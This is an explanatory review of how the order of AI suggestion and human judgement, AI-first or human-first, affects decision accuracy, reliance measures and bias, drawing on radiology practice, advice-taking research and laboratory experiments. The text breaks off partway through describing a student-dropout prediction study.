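# AI first or human first: how the order of machine suggestion and human judgement affects the reliability of decisions

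## The two workflows and how their reliability is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person and an AI system work on the same case and the person gives the final answer. Researchers have studied it in medical diagnosis, lending, content moderation and the prediction of reoffending, among other fields. In an AI-first workflow, the person sees the AI's marks or recommendation together with the case or before judging it. In a human-first workflow, the person records a judgement, then sees the AI's output and may revise that judgement. The order can affect how often the final answer is right, whose mistakes remain in it, and how much time and attention the decision takes.

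On a chest X-ray, for example, a radiologist looks for nodules, small round spots in the lung that can be early cancers. In pre-marking, software scans the image first and draws a box around every suspicious spot. The radiologist then opens the marked image and confirms, corrects or rejects each box. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such tools, and its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers systems that "identify, mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct attention to" parts of an image.

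In the opposite order, the radiologist first searches the image without the software's marks. In *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers*, a 2021 test, readers drew as many boxes as they thought necessary, then checked the software's output and gave a final answer. In a simpler version, called prompted reconsideration, the radiologist is shown only the disagreements with the software, such as a spot that the software boxed and the radiologist left unmarked.

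The order changes the radiologist's task. When the software draws its boxes first, much of the work is checking them, though the radiologist still has to search for nodules it missed. A radiologist who goes first finishes searching before seeing any of the software's boxes. If the software then points only to unmarked spots, it can help the radiologist add a missed nodule but not remove a false one. To help with false ones, it would also have to flag boxes that only the radiologist drew.

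### Variants under the same two names

Papers use different names for the two workflows. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), a study of veterinary radiologists, uses the terms "one-step" and "two-step". *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles, uses "AI-first" and "AI-follow" assistance and gives "concurrent" and "sequential" as synonyms. Each pair of names covers designs that could plausibly have different effects, so the pairs may not be interchangeable.

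*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes AI-first as giving the recommendation first, after which the person decides whether to accept it. The 2025 review instead requires the case and the AI's answer to appear at the same time. Someone who reads "nodule, upper left" before opening the image has an answer before seeing any evidence, which leaves the most room for anchoring, the bias towards the first answer a person sees. When the image and the AI's answer appear together, a person may look at either one first, and experimenters cannot tell which unless they track eye movements. Radiologists call software that shows its answer alongside the image a concurrent reader.

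In a more extreme form, the software searches the image and the radiologist looks only at the spots it marks. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* (Fujioka, Tsukada and colleagues, 2024) calls this the first-reader approach. It could save the most time, but the radiologist can only reject false marks, not find what the AI missed. No such system was licensed for clinical use when the European Society of Thoracic Imaging published its guide *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* in 2023.

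In imaging, human-first software is called a second reader, and the radiologist consults it only after reading the scan. Some workflows require the radiologist to record an impression first, and others don't. Without a record, the radiologist can easily revise that impression without noticing, and researchers have nothing to compare the final answer with. In prompted reconsideration, if the software prompts the radiologist only when their readings differ, the absence of a prompt is also advice, because the radiologist can infer that the software found nothing to dispute.

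Le and colleagues also class four "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before they accept advice, as human-first. In one, the person must request the recommendation; in another, the person decides and then updates; in a third, the recommendation appears after 30 seconds; and in the fourth, the person gets an explanation but no recommendation. Only the update design guarantees a recorded first judgement, so only that one counts as human-first here. The 2025 review and *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), which deals with clinical diagnosis, both treat help on request as a separate mode.

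*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes two other arrangements, which are neither AI first nor human first. One combines separate human and AI predictions by a rule, such as a vote, and the other delegates each case to either the human or the AI. In both, the person can judge without seeing the AI's answer.

### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

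Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the final answer is right. Sensitivity is that share among cases with the condition, and specificity is that share among cases without it.

Accuracy alone misleads when the condition is rare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses the well-known example of mammography with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. Among 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and the test finds 8 of them, but it also wrongly flags 99 of the other 990. Only about 7% of the women it flags have cancer. The test's accuracy is just under 90%, while a reader who declared all 1,000 women healthy would be 99% accurate.

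When readers draw boxes on an image, nobody can count the spots they correctly left unmarked, so specificity has to be calculated for whole images. Researchers often also report the number of false marks per image.

### The four combinations

Measures of reliance cover only what the person does with the AI's answer. On a yes-or-no question such as "does this X-ray show a nodule?", the person working alone and the AI can each be right or wrong. The counts below are invented for a set of 100 images, of which the person alone gets 80 right and the AI gets 85 right.

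| Person alone | AI | Images | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | Almost nothing: both give the same correct answer |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | The person keeps the right answer, or drops it for the AI's (overreliance) |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | The person takes the correction, or refuses it (underreliance) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Almost nothing: both give the same wrong answer |

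The order of work affects the two middle rows, which contain 25 images in total. In the outer rows, the AI gives the same answer the person would have given alone. As von Felten and colleagues point out, these rows therefore can't be used to measure reliance, because agreement may come from deference or from independent judgement. Results in the outer rows can still change if someone abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed. Pre-marking may also change how hard a person looks, and so lead them to find or miss a nodule in these rows. With more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can both be wrong but give different answers.

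Suppose two groups of readers work through these images. Compliant readers, who follow the AI readily, keep 4 of the 10 answers on which they alone were right and accept 13 of the 15 corrections. Guarded readers keep 8 of the 10 but accept only 7 of the 15. Either order might produce either group, so experiments are needed to find out which it does.

| Measure | Compliant readers | Guarded readers |
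|---|---|---|
| Right final answers, of 100 | 87 | 85 |
| Right final answers on the 15 images where the AI errs | 4 | 8 |
| Switch rate | 19 of 25 (76%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 13 of 15 (87%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 4 of 10 (40%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which a person drops their first answer for the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues introduced relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates them. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the person changes to the AI's answer when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the person keeps when the AI is wrong. A perfect user of advice would score 100% on both.

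Researchers calculate overreliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong, using different denominators. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found no settled set of measures. The compliant readers, for example, dropped 6 right answers for wrong ones. As a share of the cases where they began right and the AI was wrong, their overreliance is 6 of 10, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis divide by all initial disagreements, which gives 6 of 25, or 24%. An older convention counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice, including the 5 images that these readers would have got wrong alone, which gives 11 of 15, or 73%. Measures of underreliance, which means rejecting the AI when it is right, vary in the same way. Percentages from two studies are comparable only if the denominators match.

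Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that calling a person overreliant for accepting advice that turned out wrong confuses following the AI too often with following it on the wrong cases. A reader who switches on 15 of the 25 disagreements ends with 95 right answers if those are exactly the 15 where the AI is right. If the reader switches on the worst possible 15, the total is 75. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two answers differ, and call it excessive only when it exceeds the rate of an ideal decision-maker with the same information.

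They then split the shortfall from the ideal score into two parts. Reliance loss is the gap between the ideal score and the best score possible at the person's actual switch rate. Discrimination loss is what remains between that score and the real one. Both are fractions of the ideal's lead over the better of person and AI alone. If the ideal reader could tell every case apart and score 95, that lead would be 10 images. At 19 switches the best possible score is 91, so the compliant readers, with 87, have a reliance loss of 0.4 and a discrimination loss of 0.4. For the guarded readers the best possible is 89, and the losses are 0.6 and 0.4. By this measure the two groups are equally good at spotting the AI's mistakes, and the guarded ones simply follow it less. (A real ideal would usually score below 95, since the available information seldom settles every case.)

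These measures all require an answer given before the person sees the AI's advice. An AI-first workflow has no such answer, so the switch rate can't be calculated there. This probably explains why 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide before seeing the advice, while the 2025 review, which covered AI-assisted decisions more broadly, counted 67 AI-first sequences and 28 human-first ones. To compare the two orders, researchers need a measure that works in both. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) illustrates one, which splits the items by whether the AI was right and compares people's accuracy on each set across conditions, including one without AI help. The unaided condition is essential because images the AI gets wrong may also be hard for people, so a low score on them doesn't necessarily mean that people followed bad advice.

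### What "more reliable" can mean

The compliant readers make fewer mistakes overall, 13 against 15, but the guarded readers make fewer on the images where the AI fails, 7 against 11. An organisation might reasonably prefer compliant readers if it trusts its AI to keep performing as it did in testing, and guarded readers if it worries about a new scanner or an unfamiliar kind of patient. If the 10 and the 15 in the table were swapped, making the AI the weaker party, the guarded readers would also do better overall, with about 87 correct readings to 85.

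Reliability can also mean that different people give the same answer to the same case. A patient can fairly complain if the result depends on which radiologist was on duty, even if all of them are equally accurate. Radiologists who follow the same AI will tend to agree with one another, including on its mistakes. In a clinic where a second radiologist checks the first, this makes the check less useful, because the second can catch only errors that the two do not share.

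One workflow could therefore be more consistent and have a lower average error, yet do worse than the other on the cases where the human check was supposed to help. A claim that one workflow is "more reliable" is incomplete without the measure and the type of case it refers to.

### What a study compares the workflow with

A study can compare a workflow with the person alone, the AI alone, or a workflow in the other order. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) names most of the possible outcomes. Augmentation means that assistance improves the person's decisions, and impairment means that it worsens them. Automation means that the AI should decide by itself. Complementarity means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Both invented groups beat the unaided score of 80, so both show augmentation. Only the compliant readers, at 87, also beat the AI's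 85, so only they show complementarity.

The FDA requires test results showing that readers perform better with the software than alone. Its guidance also lists the timing of the output (concurrent or second read) among the factors to consider in designing a study. A tool can meet this requirement for improvement even if the person and the AI together perform worse than the AI alone. Neither comparison shows which order to choose.

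To compare the two orders fairly, researchers have to test both with the same AI, on the same cases, with readers of similar skill. In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, a 2015 study of colon scans, experienced readers went through every case three times, in random order: once unaided, once with the software's marks shown concurrently, and once with the software as second reader. The readings were at least a month apart so that the readers would remember less.

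Many human-first studies take a simpler approach and treat the reader's first pass as the unaided score. But a reader who knows that help is coming may search less carefully, which would lower the unaided score and exaggerate the AI's benefit. The reader also looks at the image a second time before revising the answer, which might improve it even without AI. Separating the effect of the second look from that of the AI requires another group of readers who look twice and get no advice.

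## What theory and advice-taking research predict

For an ideal reasoner, the order would make no difference. Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one X-ray in ten shows a nodule, so the odds start at 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common on images with a nodule as on images without one, and the software draws a box that is five times as common on images with a nodule. Multiplying the odds by six and by five, in either order, gives 30 to 9, or a 77% chance of a nodule. If the software reacts to the same shadow, seeing the box after the shadow raises the odds less than fivefold, but a reasoner who allows for the overlap still reaches the same answer in either order.

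This argument assumes that the radiologist examines the image equally carefully in either order. But attention is limited, and it can be sensible to give less of it to an image that reliable software has already marked as clear. The order can therefore matter even for someone who reasons perfectly but is short of time. For real people, it also matters for several other reasons.

### Why the order matters to people

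People can anchor on the AI's answer in an AI-first workflow and on their own answer in a human-first workflow. In classic experiments the anchor was an irrelevant number, so any pull towards it was a mistake. Collins points out in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that many everyday anchors, such as the sale price of the house next door, are sensible starting points, and that people go wrong only by adjusting too little. An AI's answer is usually informative too, so it is hard to distinguish anchoring on it from using it well.

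*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' own assessments with those they made with AI help, and found that on average they moved 51% of the way towards the AI. The paper calls this moderate anchoring, but a sensible person would also move about halfway if the two assessments were equally good. The experts gave the AI more weight under time pressure, but this is ambiguous too, because hurried experts have reason to trust their own readings less. An experiment cited in *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, provides clearer evidence. People who had 25 seconds to decide disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people who had 10.

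Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine because it is a machine. Raees and Papangelis link it to a belief that the system is superior. The bias depends on the source of the advice rather than its timing, so a human-first workflow doesn't rule it out. A radiologist who thinks the software is better than any colleague may readily abandon an answer they have already recorded. An AI-first workflow probably makes deferring easier, because the radiologist hasn't yet recorded an answer.

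People may also search less once they have an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with no advice and no money at stake chose "I don't know" about 35% of the time. With AI advice, this fell to 1%, and adding a monetary incentive raised it only to 7%. The experiment didn't measure how much people searched, but people who no longer notice their doubt have little reason to keep looking.

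The remaining mechanism, commitment to one's own first answer, works against the human-first order. Fogliato and colleagues list reasons people might not revise: the effort of reopening a finished analysis, reluctance to waste work already done, the discomfort of contradicting oneself, and confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits an existing belief). They also cite research in which people regretted reversing a decision more than keeping it, even though reversals improved the results.

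Even a tentative opinion can have this effect. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes experiments by Carlson and Russo (2001), in which 248 students read the evidence in a mock civil or criminal case. All of them first watched a 20-minute video, made for real jurors, that warned against hasty conclusions. Their early leanings still biased how they viewed later evidence. The same could plausibly happen in an AI-first workflow, where the AI's suggestion would create the early leaning and the image would be the later evidence.

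### What the judge-advisor experiments found

Psychologists were studying the order of judgement and advice well before AI assistants were common, mostly with human advisers. Their standard design comes from *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). A "judge" makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. This is a human-first workflow with a person in place of the AI. The results may carry over to AI. *What's the Difference?* cites an experiment in which people who took advice used it similarly whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from their peers.

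Judges in these experiments usually give advice too little weight, a tendency known as egocentric discounting. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 and reports that people typically move about a third of the way towards the adviser's number. Moving halfway is best if judge and adviser are equally good and their errors are independent. *Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, and that people gave advice less weight the further it lay from their own opinion. This second pattern is worrying for a human-first workflow, because a person who is badly wrong will be far from good advice and so may give it little weight.

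Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested whether people would use advice better if they had no opinion of their own. Students estimated the calories in 20 foods and saw estimates drawn at random from other people's guesses. They earned a small payment for each estimate close to the truth. Some students knew which food they were judging, while others saw only a letter, as in "one serving of K", and had to rely on the advice.

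| Study | What the students saw | Mean error of final estimate (calories) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (67 people) | The food; after recording an estimate, five opinions | 76.2 |
| 1 | Six opinions, never the food | 66.0 |
| 2 (89 people) | The food and six opinions together | 76.0 |
| 2 | Six opinions, never the food | 66.1 |
| 3 (92 people) | The food and five opinions together | 78.2 |
| 3 | Five opinions and an estimate from them, then the food | 66.2 |

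In every study, the students who began without knowing the food were more accurate. Holding an opinion greatly reduced accuracy. In the first study, students who knew the food started with an average error of 91.2 calories and cut it to 76.2 after seeing the advice. Averaging their own estimate with the five others would have cut it to 55.2. They kept their first estimate in 52.5% of cases. Their final estimates were about as accurate as the average of two randomly chosen opinions, although they had six.

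Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's explanation is that judges know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind anyone else's, so their own seems better supported. The judges also did not notice the harm in favouring their own estimates. In the third study, students were 44% confident in the estimates they made before learning which food they were judging and 60% confident in those they made afterwards, though the later estimates were no more accurate.

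These results are strong evidence that prior opinions lead people to waste good advice, but weaker evidence for AI-first workflows, because none of the three studies directly compares the two orders. Only the first had a human-first group, and the students in its comparison group never saw the food. The closest comparison is between the human-first group in Study 1, which had an average error of 76.2, and the group in Study 2 that saw the food and the advice together, which had an average error of 76.0. The students and the number of advisers differed, but recording a first estimate seems to have made little difference. Keeping the food hidden until people had used the advice did help. Showing a radiologist an X-ray with boxes already drawn on it might therefore not solve the problem, since the radiologist can form an opinion while looking. Reading the software's report before opening the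 image would be closer to the third study.

The advice was also unusually good when combined. Each opinion was as unreliable as the judge's own, but the average of five or six was much better, so judges lost a lot of accuracy by clinging to their own view. They would lose less with a single AI adviser no better than themselves. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel accept that giving extra weight to one's own opinion can be justified when the judge knows more than the advisers.

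Other experiments favour judging first. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, ran five studies comparing people who made an estimate before receiving advice with people who got the advice first. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of them, in which people guessed ages from photographs. In one, 605 online participants could earn a bonus for guessing within three years of the true age. Half got the advice before seeing the photograph, and the other half guessed, saw the advice and could then revise. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, so it was fairly good.

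People who got this advice first ended up close to it less often. They started from the advised number and then moved away from it in either direction, which Rader and colleagues call the push-away effect. In another of the five studies, people who got the advice first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for further cues. This is the opposite of reduced search, although looking longer at a face takes far less effort than searching an X-ray.

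In a larger experiment with 1,232 people, some received bad advice, for example that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. Those who saw it before judging anchored on it and became less accurate. People who judged first were more accurate overall, because they resisted bad advice better and did not move their estimates away from good advice. Both groups still did better than people who had no advice.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's results favour seeing advice before the case, whereas Rader and colleagues' favour judging the case first. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Most people can judge an age from a face reasonably well, so their independent guess is useful. Few know the calories in a bowl of rice. The calorie students also saw several opinions and, in the third study, had to commit to an estimate based on them before learning what the food was. Rader's participants saw a single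 number and could react against it.

There is less evidence on algorithmic advice from this tradition. *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice* (Joaquin, 2023), a master's thesis on investment decisions, found that people who got an algorithm's advice before deciding showed less conservatism (the tendency to change too little in response to new evidence) than people who got it afterwards or not at all. This result agrees with the calorie studies.

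People may be able to discount advice less without giving up the first judgement. In experiments, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked some participants to answer as another person would. Those participants clung less to their first opinions and were more accurate. Judging first may also bias the advice itself. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that people who have thought a question through are more likely to mention their own view when they ask for advice, and so anchor the adviser. This might happen with a chatbot that is told the user's theory, but not with software that analyses only the image.

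Most of these experiments asked for numerical estimates, which a person can move part of the way toward the advice. On a yes-or-no question, a person can only keep an answer or change it. Kämmer and colleagues found weaker evidence of discounting in such choices, where people often adopted advice and sometimes relied on it more than the adviser's record justified. The size of the effect in calorie estimates is therefore weak evidence of how often a radiologist will abandon a "no nodule" judgement.

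### When each order wins on a yes-or-no question

For yes-or-no decisions, these opposing effects come down to two rates. Let *a* be the rate at which people adopt the AI's answer when they are wrong and it is right, and *b* the rate at which they adopt it when they are right and it is wrong. In a human-first workflow, *a* is the relative AI reliance defined earlier, and 1 − *b* is relative self-reliance. Then:

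accuracy = P(both right) + P(human wrong, AI right) × *a* + P(human right, AI wrong) × (1 − *b*)

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula when the person's errors and the AI's are independent. The formula assumes nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with. For an AI-first workflow, "human right" has to mean that the person would have been right alone. The formula also leaves out any effect of the AI on how carefully people look.

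Changing the order from human-first to AI-first changes *a* and *b* and leaves the rest of the formula alone. AI-first is more accurate when

(rise in *a*) × P(human wrong, AI right) > (rise in *b*) × P(human right, AI wrong)

If Rader and colleagues' results carried over to yes-or-no questions, seeing advice first would lower *a* and raise *b*, and human-first would produce more reliable decisions however good the AI was. If AI-first instead makes people more willing to follow all advice, good and bad, both rates rise, and the better order depends on whether the AI or the person is more often right when they disagree.

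Suppose a person is right 75% of the time and an AI's errors are independent of the person's. For human-first, *a* is 0.34 and *b* is 0.20, the averages Berger and colleagues report across ten datasets, although the same people judged the same cases with and without advice in only five of them. The AI-first values, *a* = 0.60 and *b* = 0.45, are assumptions chosen to represent people who follow the AI much more readily.

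| | AI right 85% of the time | AI right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63.75% | 48.75% |
| Human wrong, AI right | 21.25% | 16.25% |
| Human right, AI wrong | 11.25% | 26.25% |
| Both wrong | 3.75% | 8.75% |
| **Accuracy, human-first** | **80.0%** | **75.3%** |
| **Accuracy, AI-first** | **82.7%** | **72.9%** |

With the better AI, the human-first figure is 63.75 + 21.25 × 0.34 + 11.25 × 0.80, or 80.0%. Over 1,000 cases, switching to AI-first adds about 55 accepted corrections and loses about 28 answers that the person had right, a net gain of 27. With the weaker AI, the switch adds 42 and loses 66, and the AI-first workflow does worse than the person alone. The better AI alone would score 85%, higher than either workflow.

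In this example the two orders do equally well when the AI is right about 74% of the time, almost exactly the person's own accuracy. The share of cases where only the AI is right, minus the share where only the person is right, always equals the AI's accuracy minus the person's. A change of order that raises *a* and *b* by the same amount therefore helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and hurts when it is less accurate. Here the rises are nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. If AI-first raised *a* only to 0.50, with *b* still at 0.45, the AI would have to be right about 82% of the time before AI-first did better.

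Like Guo and colleagues, Berger and colleagues separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They do this with signal detection theory, which measures discrimination and response bias. Discrimination is the gap between *a* and *b* after converting each to a position on the normal curve. Response bias, the reluctance to accept advice of any kind, is the average of the two positions with its sign reversed. In the example, discrimination is 0.43 for human-first and 0.38 for AI-first, so the assumed change of order hardly affects it. Response bias falls from 0.63, a clear reluctance to accept advice, to about −0.06, which is close to neutral. People in the example therefore become more willing to follow the AI without getting better at spotting its mistakes. An order that improved discrimination could lead to more reliable decisions even with a weaker AI.

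The rates also vary widely between tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had crowdworkers in Japan make a prediction, see AI advice and decide again. The AI was right 70% of the time, and people's first answers were right 64% of the time. With a single AI adviser, *a* was 0.59 and *b* 0.51 when people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The rates were 0.36 and 0.27 when they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, and 0.42 and 0.44 when they predicted whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. In the dating task, then, people followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. All three tasks were human-first, yet the income rates are close to those assumed above for AI-first, so the task can evidently matter as much as the assumed effect of the order.

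### What correlated errors change

The assumption of independent errors is often unrealistic, since a blurred image can mislead both the radiologist and the software. When the two make more of the same errors, cases where only the person is wrong and cases where only the AI is wrong fall by the same number. If each falls by 5 percentage points with the 85% AI, to 16.25% and 6.25%, human-first accuracy drops from 80.0% to 79.3% and AI-first accuracy from 82.7% to 81.9%. Both workflows lose a little accuracy because the AI can correct fewer of the person's mistakes, but the gap between them barely changes.

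The gap is stable only because *a* and *b* rise by almost the same amount. When they don't, overlap in errors can change which order gives better decisions. Cases where only the AI is right outnumber those where only the person is right by 1.9 to 1 with independent errors, and by 2.6 to 1 with the overlap. If AI-first raised *b* by twice as much as *a*, human-first would therefore be better with independent errors, and AI-first would be better with the overlap. When the AI is less accurate than the person, the same overlap favours human-first. In general, as errors overlap more, the choice of order depends more on whether the person or the AI is more accurate, and less on how well people select which advice to follow.

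Overlap could also raise the adoption rate *b*. If the AI tends to fail on images that people find hard, even those who get such an image right may be unsure and easily talked out of their answer. Overlap also makes agreement between a person and the AI weaker evidence than it seems, and overlooking this is called correlation neglect. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people's decisions correlated more with other people's than with a machine's. An AI that is no more accurate than a second radiologist may therefore still catch more of the first one's mistakes.

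## Laboratory experiments that compare the two orders directly

In the yes-or-no formula, which order is better depends on how the order affects *a* and *b*, the rates at which people adopt right and wrong advice. Researchers measure this effect by randomly assigning people to one order or the other. They have mostly done this online with members of the public, who make 3 to 40 decisions and usually earn a few dollars.

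### Early evidence for judging first

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one setting, 1,156 people estimated how likely criminal defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested before it. In the other, 732 people estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each person saw 40 short profiles drawn from real records and answered on a scale from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. The algorithm was a working statistical model, about as accurate as the risk tools US courts used at the time.

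Green and Chen tested six conditions, three of which matter here. One group never saw the algorithm's estimate, an AI-first group saw it next to the profile, and a human-first group recorded an estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then estimated again. Each prediction scored 1 minus the squared error. Someone who gave a borrower a 20% risk of default would score 0.96 if the borrower repaid and 0.36 if the borrower defaulted.

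| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| AI-first | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Human-first, first estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Human-first, final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Human-first participants did better than AI-first participants in both settings, but the differences, though statistically significant, were very small. Green and Chen calculated that AI-first participants would have done as well as the human-first group if the algorithm had been about 1% better. Both groups did worse than the algorithm alone.

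Surprisingly, the human-first group's first estimates, made before people saw the algorithm's number for that case, were clearly better than the estimates of people who never saw the algorithm. Green and Chen think the algorithm was training people, because its number after each case showed them what a sensible estimate looked like. Some of the benefit of human-first therefore came from learning across cases.

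Treating first answers as an unaided score can also understate the benefit of machine suggestions. For the defendants, human-first participants improved by 0.010 between their first and final estimates, but their final estimates were 0.032 better than those of the unaided group. Without that separate group, the measured benefit would have been about two-thirds smaller.

Judging first didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. In both settings, the human-first group did not rely more on the algorithm when its prediction was more accurate. Average scores were higher in conditions where people copied the algorithm's number more often, so the small advantage of human-first may have come from following the algorithm more. The order had a clearer effect on racial bias. AI-first participants' departures from the algorithm raised their risk estimates for Black defendants relative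 to white defendants by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points in the human-first group.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether cognitive forcing designs reduce overreliance. In the experiment, 199 Mechanical Turk workers saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others it failed to detect that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

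Two AI-first designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Of the three forcing designs, one made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, one made them click a button to request it, and the only human-first one had them record their own answer first.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI-first | Cognitive forcing |
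|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people in those groups still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI. Their accuracy over all meals was about the same as in the AI-first designs, probably because they also accepted correct advice less often. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so it would have scored 75% alone. Given that error rate, the figures imply that people who received correct advice chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time in the AI-first designs and 67% with cognitive forcing. Correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so this loss roughly cancelled the gain from reduced overreliance.

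The benefit also varied between people. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% among participants who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the rest, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Staff who can choose how to use an AI may therefore drop the design that best protects them from its mistakes.

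### Legal judgements before and after wrong advice

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at how wrong advice affects judgement. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants, each from seven witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

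All participants read the statements first. The AI-first group then saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and gave their own judgement with the rating no longer on the screen. The human-first group did the same two steps in reverse. Participants could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low.

In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66% of the human-first group judged correctly before seeing it, compared with only 37% of the AI-first group, who had already seen it. Wrong advice can evidently lead many people to misjudge a case they could otherwise have judged correctly.

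However, judging first did not protect the final decision. Once the human-first group saw the wrong rating, the share with the right answer fell from 66% to 43%. In the AI-first group, 34% were right at the same step, a difference that was not statistically significant. The accurate first judgements were still on record, but they could help only if someone reviewed them. Agudo and colleagues suggest having an outside auditor or committee examine disagreements between the person and the AI.

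Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong rating, 15 in the AI-first group and 10 in the human-first group. Nearly half of each group settled on "medium" instead, which counted as a mistake because the statements pointed clearly one way. A measure that counts only full agreement with the AI would miss this kind of harm.

In the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of the AI-first group judged both correctly after seeing its ratings, compared with 35% of the human-first group, who had not yet seen them. These figures suggest that showing the AI's ratings first helps about as much when the AI is right as it hurts when the AI is wrong.

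The second experiment produced different results. It had 260 Spanish-speaking participants and nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. Participants now gave their own judgement of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100, and Agudo and colleagues removed the more ambiguous witness statements. One measure of accuracy is the gap between the average guilt ratings for defendants incriminated by the statements and those cleared by them. A wider gap means better judgement.

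| Gap in guilt ratings (points) | Judged before seeing the AI | Judged after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 58.9 | 64.4 |
| AI wrong | 61.7 | 42.6 |

Seeing wrong advice narrowed the gap by about 19 points, while seeing right advice widened it by fewer than 6. Right advice probably still had a small benefit, because a test combining the incriminated and cleared defendants found a significant effect in that direction. Agudo and colleagues tested the two kinds of defendant separately, found no significant difference between the groups on either, and concluded that the benefit had disappeared. The researchers had also deliberately made the cases easy, so right advice could improve judgements only a little.

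As before, the advantage of judging first was gone once both groups had seen the AI's rating. In the three cases with wrong advice, 31% of the human-first group and 30% of the AI-first group were right every time.

### An experiment in which judging first increased overreliance

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found that a human-first workflow can make overreliance worse. They recruited 300 people online through Prolific and analysed data from 298, with 152 in an AI-first workflow and 146 in a human-first one. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw a table with grades, exams passed, family background and tuition payments for each of 15 second-year students from a real Portuguese dataset. For each student, they predicted graduation or dropout, knowing that those at risk could get extra help.

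Spillner and colleagues simulated the AI, fixing its answers in advance so that it was right about 11 students and wrong about 4 (73% accuracy). They did this because they wanted an AI about as good as the participants, and even simple real models scored above 95% on this dataset. Half of each group also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three facts about the student that best fitted the AI's prediction. Participants did not learn whether any answer was right until the end.

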